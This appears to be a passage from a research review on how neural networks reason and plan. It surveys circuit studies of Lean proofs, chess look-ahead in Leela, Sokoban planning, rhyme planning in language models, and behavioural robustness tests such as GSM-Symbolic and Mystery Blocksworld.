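Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next command in very short Lean proofs. Some problems use a single rule, such as proving "*p* and *q*" from a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. Others combine rules. To prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" from the same two proofs, the model has to prove "*p* and *q*" and then use it as the left half of the "or".

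The circuits for problems that combined rules contained components missing from the circuits for the separate rules, so the models were not simply reusing their mechanism for each rule. Switching off these additional components in one model lowered its accuracy on combined problems but preserved most of its accuracy on single rules. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts and gets a reward for correct ones, improved combined proofs most in the models whose combined circuits had the largest share of additional components.

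In these models, combining rules requires mechanisms beyond those that apply each rule. This is evidence against a simple version of the sufficiency claim, which holds that a model that can apply every rule needs nothing more to build a proof.

Sheng and Fu also identify a weakness in claims that two models share a circuit. The ten highest-scoring heads in the two models they compared overlapped heavily, but many heads had equal scores and the software always broke ties in the same way. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply. Studies that compare lists of top heads across tasks could have the same problem.

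Of the studies here, this one comes closest to formal mathematics, but its tasks are still much simpler than proving a real theorem. The models processed sequences of at most 128 tokens and trained on only nine kinds of problem. They never had to search a library of theorems or recover from a failed attempt.

### Word problems and Constructive Circuit Amplification

School word problems introduce ordinary language and several calculations that depend on one another. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to improve models on such problems by training only a small part of each model.

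For each problem, the researchers first generate one correct and one incorrect solution and find the token at which the incorrect one goes wrong. In one example about a school year group of 67 pupils, the model has correctly worked out the number of boys and noted that 6 girls were absent. Continuing with "but the" leads to the right answer, while "but no" leads to a wrong one. The researchers then search for a small set of attention components and neurons that favour the better token when their output is doubled. Finally, they train only that set.

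They tested the method on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of 100 word problems by changing details such as names and numbers. The table shows the gain in percentage points for three kinds of training. LoRA, the comparison method, is a common technique that trains a small number of added weights.

| Model | Original accuracy | Selected components | Share of components trained | No restriction on components | LoRA |
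|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | +7.4 | 0.17% | +6.8 | +4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | +11.4 | 1.59% | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | +4.4 | 0.44% | +4.2 | +5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | +5.5 | 0.25% | +6.7 | +0.7 |

Training the selected components had small side effects, changing scores on general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions by no more than 2 points. The largest change was an improvement.

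The gains are real, but training on the same critical tokens worked about as well when any component could change, with similarly small side effects. This undermines the idea that the gains come from finding a mathematics circuit. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the moment at which a solution goes wrong. Choosing that moment more carefully helped in all four models, whereas selecting components helped in only two, and by less than a point.

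The test problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, so the models may have learned how to handle particular templates rather than how to reason better in general. Prakash and colleagues show that changing a few components is enough to raise the scores, but they don't show what those components compute. The components could track quantities, interpret phrases such as "but the", or do something else, so the results can't support any of the three claims about symbol-like mechanisms.

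### Contest problems and Thinking Sparks

Most reasoning models get much of their skill from post-training, the training that follows learning from general text. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become active in a model's circuits only after this stage. They switched off 5 to 10 of these "reasoning heads" while the model worked on problems from AIME and AMC, two American mathematics contests, and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For comparison, they switched off heads from a circuit for trivia questions.

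The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two models that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 18.6 |
| 1.5B, reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 |
| 1.5B, trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
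| 7B, reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 | 35.8 |
| 7B, trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 | 34.3 |

Park and colleagues treat the losses in the smaller model as evidence that the new heads contribute to reasoning. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. The trivia heads mattered far more, since the model solved no problems without them. In the larger model, switching off the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score by 13.3 points, or four problems. The reasoning heads therefore seem unlikely to be the main source of either model's mathematical ability.

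The mixed results may be due to how the researchers found the heads. They compared how the original and post-trained models begin their answers. The post-trained models tend to open with phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem", while the originals start more formally. Heads that distinguish these openings may control the style of an answer more than any mathematical step.

Other experiments in the same study had larger effects. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after further training on worked solutions, switching off about ten newly active heads often brought scores close to zero. After reinforcement learning on school word problems, a different set of heads became active. When Park and colleagues halved the output of those heads in the original model, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, but its scores rose from 56% to 63% on MATH, a broader set of problems, and from 38.5% to 42.1%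 on AMC. A general mechanism for handling variables should help with all three tests, so these heads probably do something more specialised.

### The missing test of reuse

As of the end of 2026, the hardest task for which researchers in these studies have both located components and explained what they do is a single step in a chain of deductions on short, artificial problems. For school word problems and contest mathematics, researchers have found components that change a model's scores but have not determined what those components compute. None of the studies covers research mathematics, and none of the models has more than 70 billion parameters.

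None of them tested the ABA/ABB heads on mathematics either, so the direct test of the reuse claim is still missing.

The experiment looks feasible because both lines of research use models from the same families. Yang and colleagues found the heads in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 models, and Nguyen and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues studied instruction-tuned versions of these models. Researchers could locate the heads with random-token puzzles, check that they still work in the instruction-tuned versions, and switch them off while the model solves algebra problems with unfamiliar variable names.

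Researchers would need to measure how removing these heads affects tasks without variables, as well as making the usual comparison with other heads in the same layers. In Park and colleagues' smaller model, removing a few trivia heads wrecked the model's mathematics, even though those heads have no special connection to mathematics.

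## Circuit studies of planning in chess, Sokoban and text

Researchers have traced how networks plan in more detail than how they reason about mathematics, mainly because they could study networks that play a single game. In a game, software can work out the best moves, and the layout of the board suggests where in the network to look for a plan.

### What counts as planning inside a network

A model can end a line of verse with a perfect rhyme without having planned it. Researchers often look for planning by training a probe to predict a model's later output from its current activity. But Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that such a probe would also succeed on a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no plan.

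They therefore ask for two kinds of causal evidence. In forward planning, a model's internal representation of a later word or idea causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned one. For example, if a model already represents "Austin" when it has read only "The capital of Texas", and deleting that representation stops it from naming Austin later, that is forward planning. It isn't backward planning, because the next word, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was.

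A network could also have a plan without having searched for it, much as a chess player may have memorized a winning sequence. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

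Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program that explores many possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the policy network, which takes a single position and gives a probability to every legal move. A slightly smaller version of this network, playing without the program, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

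The policy network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its score for a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares involved in them.

To test this, they needed positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much weaker network did not. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a puzzle is the second by the player who starts.

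In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. The researchers changed the position slightly at h6 so that Leela no longer favoured the knight move. They then patched Leela's activity on the altered position into its processing of the original, one square and layer at a time, and measured how far its preference for the knight move fell.

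| Layers | Square where patching did the most damage | What is special about the square |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The two versions of the board differ here |
| Middle | h4 | The rook will land here on the third move |
| Late | g6 | The knight lands here on the first move |

The evidence of look-ahead comes from the middle layers. The square h4 looks the same on both boards and plays no part in the move Leela has to choose, yet the network's preference for the knight move depended on information stored there.

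The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced Leela's log odds for the right move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

Information about the third move has to get from that move's landing square to the first move's, where it can affect the decision. Much of it seems to pass through one attention head in layer 12, L12H12, which Jenner and colleagues describe as moving information "backward in time". In the example, this head would carry information from h4 to g6. The researchers set just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero, the L12H12 weight connecting those two landing squares. In more than 10% of puzzles,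 this reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5. Removing that weight had a far larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. But the effect was that large in only a minority of puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

Other heads seem to compute the effects of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found that the attention of 78 of 360 heads follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. When the researchers blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

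A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Such high accuracy is possible partly because each puzzle has only one good continuation.

Leela's look-ahead fits backward planning, because its representation of a later rook move influences its choice of the knight move that prepares it. Forward planning, as Hanna and Ameisen define it, is harder to apply. Leela analyses each new position from scratch, so the plan it forms before the knight move can't cause it to move the rook later.

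### Longer lines and different kinds of position

Jenner and colleagues studied look-ahead only as far as the third move, along a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended their methods to the fifth and seventh moves and found that the mechanism depends strongly on the type of position.

Cruz classified puzzles by where the pieces land, numbering each new square in order. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands somewhere else. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles but mattered much less in the others. Two other heads had strong effects in 111 puzzles, but no single head did in 122 or 123 puzzles. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was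 more active when it didn't.

This qualifies the original result. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Their averages therefore mostly describe positions where the mechanism is strongest.

Within that kind of position, however, the mechanism seems fairly general. The fifth move had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the fourth move captures on the third move's square and the fifth goes to a new square. This is the 112 pattern, two moves later. The effect was barely visible in 11233 puzzles, where the opponent's fourth move and the player's fifth land on the same new square. Cruz concludes that L12H12 responds to certain patterns of landing squares whether they occur at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. That would be a modest form of reuse, with one head serving several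 stages of the same plan.

The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. A probe could predict the landing square of the seventh move better than a probe on a random network, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz considers the seventh move near the limit. The seventh move is only the starting player's fourth, so the chain is short compared with a long proof.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which two continuations were about equally good. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one continuation often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. This suggests that Leela considers the later consequences of both. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the activity of a newer Leela network into simpler units. They found that the paths leading to different candidate moves run largely in parallel,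 which is compatible with Cruz's conclusion.

Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. That distinction may matter less for scaling than how widely the patterns apply. L12H12 works for many squares and at several stages of a line, but it works better for some kinds of tactics than for others. A general procedure for looking ahead would work equally well for all of them.

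### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but the final output was a different move. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

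Look-ahead worked much as usual in the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move still had an unusually large causal effect, L12H12 still carried information from that square, and probes predicted it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The failure seems to come later in the network. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the network still favoured the right move after its last attention step and changed its choice only in the final feed-forward layer.

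Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, because most forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. To test this, they edited activity in a late layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

That is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes. But in a broader set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before, so the edit did more than recover solutions the network had already found. A bolder network may simply be better at puzzles, because they often reward sacrifices.

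Lin and colleagues describe a related failure in the newer network. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace the mistake to the network giving too much weight to a defensive consideration involving one of White's own pawns. This explanation is based on a single position.

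These results count against the sufficiency claim in chess, because a working look-ahead mechanism does not guarantee a good move. Leela's choice also depends on how much weight later layers give the look-ahead output relative to general preferences.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in the following studies have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area.

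The main network in these studies is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Unlike a transformer, it is recurrent, meaning it keeps an internal state and updates it repeatedly. The DRC stores a set of numbers for every square of the board. It updates each square by combining the numbers for that square and its neighbours, using small grids of weights called kernels, which are the same everywhere on the board. It runs through its three layers three times before each action, then carries its state over to the next action so it can continue planning while it plays.

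The DRC learned through reinforcement learning and had no built-in model of the game for simulating future moves, so any ability to plan had to emerge from training.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the network's activations at each square to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto that square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. When these predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

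To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. The network normally took the short route. They then edited its internal state to replace the representation of the short route with that of the first step of the longer one. Depending on the layer they edited, the network took the longer route in 90% to 99% of levels when the choice was about the player's path, and in 56% to 81% when it was about a box's path. Random edits of similar strength succeeded at most 34% of the time. The represented route therefore controls a whole series of actions, even though the researchers specified only part of the route.

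Taufeeque and colleagues tested harder levels, where a greedy approach fails. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the network's state changed a box's direction as intended 49% of the time. This rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted the edit as a success if any of them worked. Many of the failures seem to have occurred because the network did not make pushes that would obviously have ruined the level. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually found and followed a better one.

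### The benefit of thinking time

The DRC also plays better if it can compute for longer before it acts. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait for six steps before its first action, its success rate rose by 4.7%, and the gain was larger on levels with long solutions. During the wait, the plan that their probe read from the network became longer and more accurate. Without the extra steps, the network sometimes put its first box in place too early and blocked the others. Performance fell slightly when the wait was longer than 16 steps.

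The network had also learned to delay while it planned. It sometimes walked in a circle before a push that it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The researchers then added an action that does nothing and gave it a slightly smaller penalty than moving. The network replaced some of its circling with standing still, but spent just as many steps on the two combined. This supports the view that the network benefits from the extra time rather than the movement.

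### How the network builds a plan

Probes can show that a plan exists without explaining where it comes from. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly explained this by examining the network's weights. The network's main state has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers identified 59 of them as path channels. A high value in one of these channels means, for example, that a box on that square will move right.

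To check this, they repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing that of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Most of the long-term plan therefore seems to be in the path channels.

Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

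1. It marks short pieces of path next to the box and next to the target.
2. Certain kernels extend each piece by a square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when something is in the way.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels spread these values back along the path, which erases routes that lead nowhere.
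4. If both routes survive, "down" and "right" suppress each other at the square where the box stands. The stronger one wins, and the network drops the other route.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step by removing the connections through which the two directions suppress each other. Both routes then stayed active.

They also used their account to extend the network to a larger board. It had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, including the outer walls, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, which they say keeps longer paths stable. This illustrates the problem behind the depth claim, since the procedure was general enough for the larger board but its signal was too weak without the change.

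### Whether the Sokoban network searches

Bush and colleagues interpret the DRC's behaviour as a parallel, bidirectional search, with the network extending several routes at once from both boxes and targets. They also saw it replace routes that turned out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues were more sceptical in their 2024 study, finding strong evidence of a plan but very limited evidence of search. They couldn't find several plans represented at the same time, or train a probe to read the value of each plan. Extra thinking time also didn't help most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions. They had low confidence in this conclusion because the network might search in some other way.

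The later study of path channels, by four of the same researchers, supports the bidirectional account and shows two complete routes active at once before one suppresses the other. The earlier failure to find competing plans is therefore now weak evidence against them.

The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the network evaluates its plans. It doesn't appear to estimate the reward for each route and compare the results. The values in the path channels don't fall as a route gets longer, although every extra step reduces the network's reward. The network usually picks shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner, and a built-in preference for some directions can break ties. The DRC generates alternatives and selects among them, as a search does, but its evaluation is a by-product of how it builds the routes. It seems fair to call this a simple kind of search, though it differs from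 textbook search algorithms.

### Planning one word ahead

Unlike chess and Sokoban, text has no board, so evidence of planning has to come from words that depend on later words. A simple example is the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to write "accountant" should write "an" first.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five usually got "a" right, but a model can do that by always choosing "a", which is much more common than "an". When "an" was correct, the two smallest models never chose it, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes did, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time.

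Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to see how the models made this choice. A transcoder is a network that imitates a feed-forward layer using a much larger set of units, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and each tends to stand for a single idea. Before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an", features for "accountant" were active, and they activated other features that made "an" more likely.

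The researchers then switched off the features for the planned word in examples that a model had got right, and multiplied them by five in examples that it had got wrong. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which suggests that the models need a plan mainly when the right answer differs from their usual output. Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models seem to have a rudimentary form of the mechanism.

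Hanna and Ameisen also found planning features in the models that succeeded at a second task, where the prompt says that there were five dogs and four left, and the model must continue with "is 1" rather than "are". This task addresses the objection that "an accountant" is a familiar phrase, which a model might produce as if it were one long word, because "is 1" is hardly a stock phrase. Some smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so the ability they lacked was backward planning, which here means using the upcoming number to choose the verb.

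### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet requires planning over a longer distance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

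Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features also influenced the middle of the line, where the "rabbit" features supported the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

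Lindsey and colleagues also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the new line ended with the word they had activated, and the model often rewrote the rest of the line to fit. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some of its plans.

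The Qwen-3 models did much less of this. In the larger ones, Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit that handles the rhyme mostly near the end of the second line. There, attention heads attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound, such as "-ayed". The model then looks for a word that has this sound and fits the sentence.

They also edited the features that represent the sound at the end of the first line, suppressing the original rhyme and boosting a different one. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes without editing, so it does plan forwards. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the new line and asked the model, still steered towards the new rhyme, to supply it. The model did no better with this line than with the line it had written for the original rhyme. The edit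 had changed the words in the middle, but not in a way that prepared for the new ending.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme in the second line and the words before it. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

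Maar and colleagues then gave each model second lines it had written, with the first line and the final word removed. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan both forwards and backwards.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they set different standards. In the test by Maar and colleagues, even a slight tendency for lines to lead towards their rhymes is enough to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether changing the plan produces a line that leads towards the new rhyme better than the old line did, which is harder to show. Their method also missed many rhyme features, so they may have changed only part of the plan. Small models probably do some backward planning, but it seems weak compared with what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

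Backward planning may develop slowly because of how language models are trained. A model that learns to predict existing text always sees the correct earlier words, so it never has to continue from its own wrong choice of "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could encourage more planning. If so, their results may understate the planning in more heavily trained models.

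### Comparison with the three-stage rule circuit

Some of these mechanisms resemble the circuit that solves ABA puzzles, whose retrieval heads fetch whichever token fills a given role. L12H12 similarly connects the landing squares of the first and third moves, whichever squares those are. The rhyme circuit in Qwen-3 is perhaps the closest match, because it finds the end of the previous line by its place in the poem and fetches whatever sound is there. But this is the part of the couplet mechanism that involves the least planning, since the model can fetch the rhyme just before writing the rhyming word.

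Other parts are not symbol-like. Leela has separate heads for knights, bishops and rooks, as expected from the training experiments. The "rabbit" features in Claude represent a particular word rather than a slot that any word could fill.

Planning also requires iteration, which the ABA puzzle does not. The DRC can plan 50 steps ahead because it applies the same kernels repeatedly. Its designers built that repetition into the network, whereas a transformer has different weights in each layer and can reapply them only by writing out intermediate steps. The DRC's long plans therefore support the depth claim for a network with a built-in loop, but provide little evidence about a language model that answers in a single pass.

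These networks also add a comparison of alternatives. Leela weighs different lines of play, and the DRC chooses between routes. The forgotten puzzles show that this comparison can fail even when the network has looked ahead correctly.

Leela was trained only on chess and the DRC only on Sokoban, so neither can be used to test the claim that components are reused across domains. General language models can play strategy games, but their results don't show which components they use. None of the text studies switched off the ABA heads to see whether a model could still plan.

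The limited evidence from language models suggests that planning is several abilities with different mechanisms. Hanna and Ameisen found that in several tasks, features for a planned word activated features that prepare for it, but the circuits differed between tasks. The same model could choose "an" because it planned to say "accountant", yet largely fail to plan a couplet. They describe planning in these models as piecemeal and suggest that a model learns it first where it is common and most useful for predicting text.

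## Behavioural tests with altered problems and graded difficulty

The companies behind the strongest language models keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't patch or ablate those models, but they can change a problem and see whether the answers change.

If a model reasons over variables, it should do equally well when a problem has new names, new numbers or an added irrelevant detail. If it solves long problems by applying a rule repeatedly, its accuracy should fall gradually as composition depth increases, rather than dropping sharply at a certain size.

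A model may fail either kind of test for at least three reasons. It may lack the mechanism. It may have the mechanism but receive a prompt that doesn't activate it strongly enough, as with Gemma 2-2B on ABA puzzles with only one example. Or the mechanism may work while the model fails at something else, such as reading the question, counting letters or writing a very long answer. Success is also ambiguous, because the model may have seen the problem in training.

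### School word problems with new numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates. It generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them. Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers usually lowered them more.

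They also made the problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a rate of 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes brings the cost to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. Each problem in a last set contained a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

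| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally. The results with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. Two of the four models in the table lost essentially no accuracy, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops aren't statistically significant under a test their critics prefer. The added clauses greatly reduced the small models' accuracy but hardly affected o1-preview's.

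The irrelevant clauses lowered every model's accuracy. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

That is a real mistake, but it probably isn't a failure to handle variables. The models kept track of every quantity but used one they should have ignored. A perfect symbolic program would also return 185 if given the wrong equation. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) provides some support for this reading. On GSM-Symbolic problems, models that wrote code for a computer to run were less robust than models that reasoned in words. The computer handles variables exactly, but if the model has misunderstood the question, the computer carries out the wrong calculation.

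These scores are now outdated. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems and found that distracting context caused performance to collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model. Stronger models also handled most changes in format and wording.

The later *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to harder problems, taken from the AIME contest. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, which the study calls an anomaly. Open models generally did worse, and some scored zero on certain tasks. But all the models coped fairly well with transformations that replaced words with other words. The open models struggled mainly with distorted syntax and visual encodings of the text, which test reading more than reasoning over variables.

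Even the best models aren't fully robust to altered problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) alters olympiad-level problems by renaming variables, adding distractions and changing the setting, and gives examples in which frontier models lose accuracy. Because these examples were selected, they don't show how often such failures happen.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most letter-string analogies. Critics suspected that the model was relying on familiarity with the usual alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore scrambled the alphabet. Theirs begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If [x y l k] becomes [x y l w], then [b f z t] should become [b f z n], because *n* now follows *t*. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, giving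 [b f z j].

In a larger test, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compared 263 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems that reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with other symbols. On simple problems, people did well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply on the altered ones. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, so they seemed to understand the set-up.

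Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits with one entry missing. Replacing the digits with other symbols had little effect on accuracy, as expected if the models tracked roles. But accuracy dropped sharply when the missing entry was no longer in the bottom right corner. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar pattern inside models, where signals for a relation depended on the format of the prompt.

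In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled alphabet requires precise counting, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it performed as well as people. GPT-4 used the code only to find each letter's position in the alphabet, and solved the analogy itself.

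However, the experiment changed two things at once. GPT-4 had to answer without any explanation when it had no code, but it usually wrote out its reasoning when it used code, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better counting. Either way, GPT-4 could find the rule, so its earlier failures didn't show that it lacked the ability.

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the same kind of problem to five recent models. GPT-5.4 ran at its high reasoning setting and the others at their defaults. The figure for people comes from the earlier study by Webb and colleagues.

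| | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People | not given | 51.5% |

A scrambled alphabet is no longer an obstacle for the best model. All the problems used one alphabet, though, and earlier versions of the test have been online for years, so contamination is possible. The weaker models' errors were uneven. When the letters were two places apart and the task was to replace one that didn't belong, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. Qwen did far better overall, so it probably struggled with this operation rather than with unfamiliar alphabets in general.

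### Planning problems with renamed actions

A similar dispute concerns Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one at a time. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) uses problems like this to test whether language models plan or merely retrieve plans from stored knowledge of the world. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld replaces names such as "pick-up" with words that don't hint at the original meaning. The rules and the shortest plans stay the same, so the renaming wouldn't affect a conventional planning program.

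Early models did much worse on altered Blocksworld problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.5% of the ordinary problems but did very poorly on the Mystery version, and treats this as a sign of approximate retrieval. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) later reported that GPT-4o's score fell from 35.5% to zero and Claude 3.5's from 54.8% to zero.

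Models trained to write long reasoning did better than earlier models. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). These problems had at most five blocks and needed no more than 16 steps.

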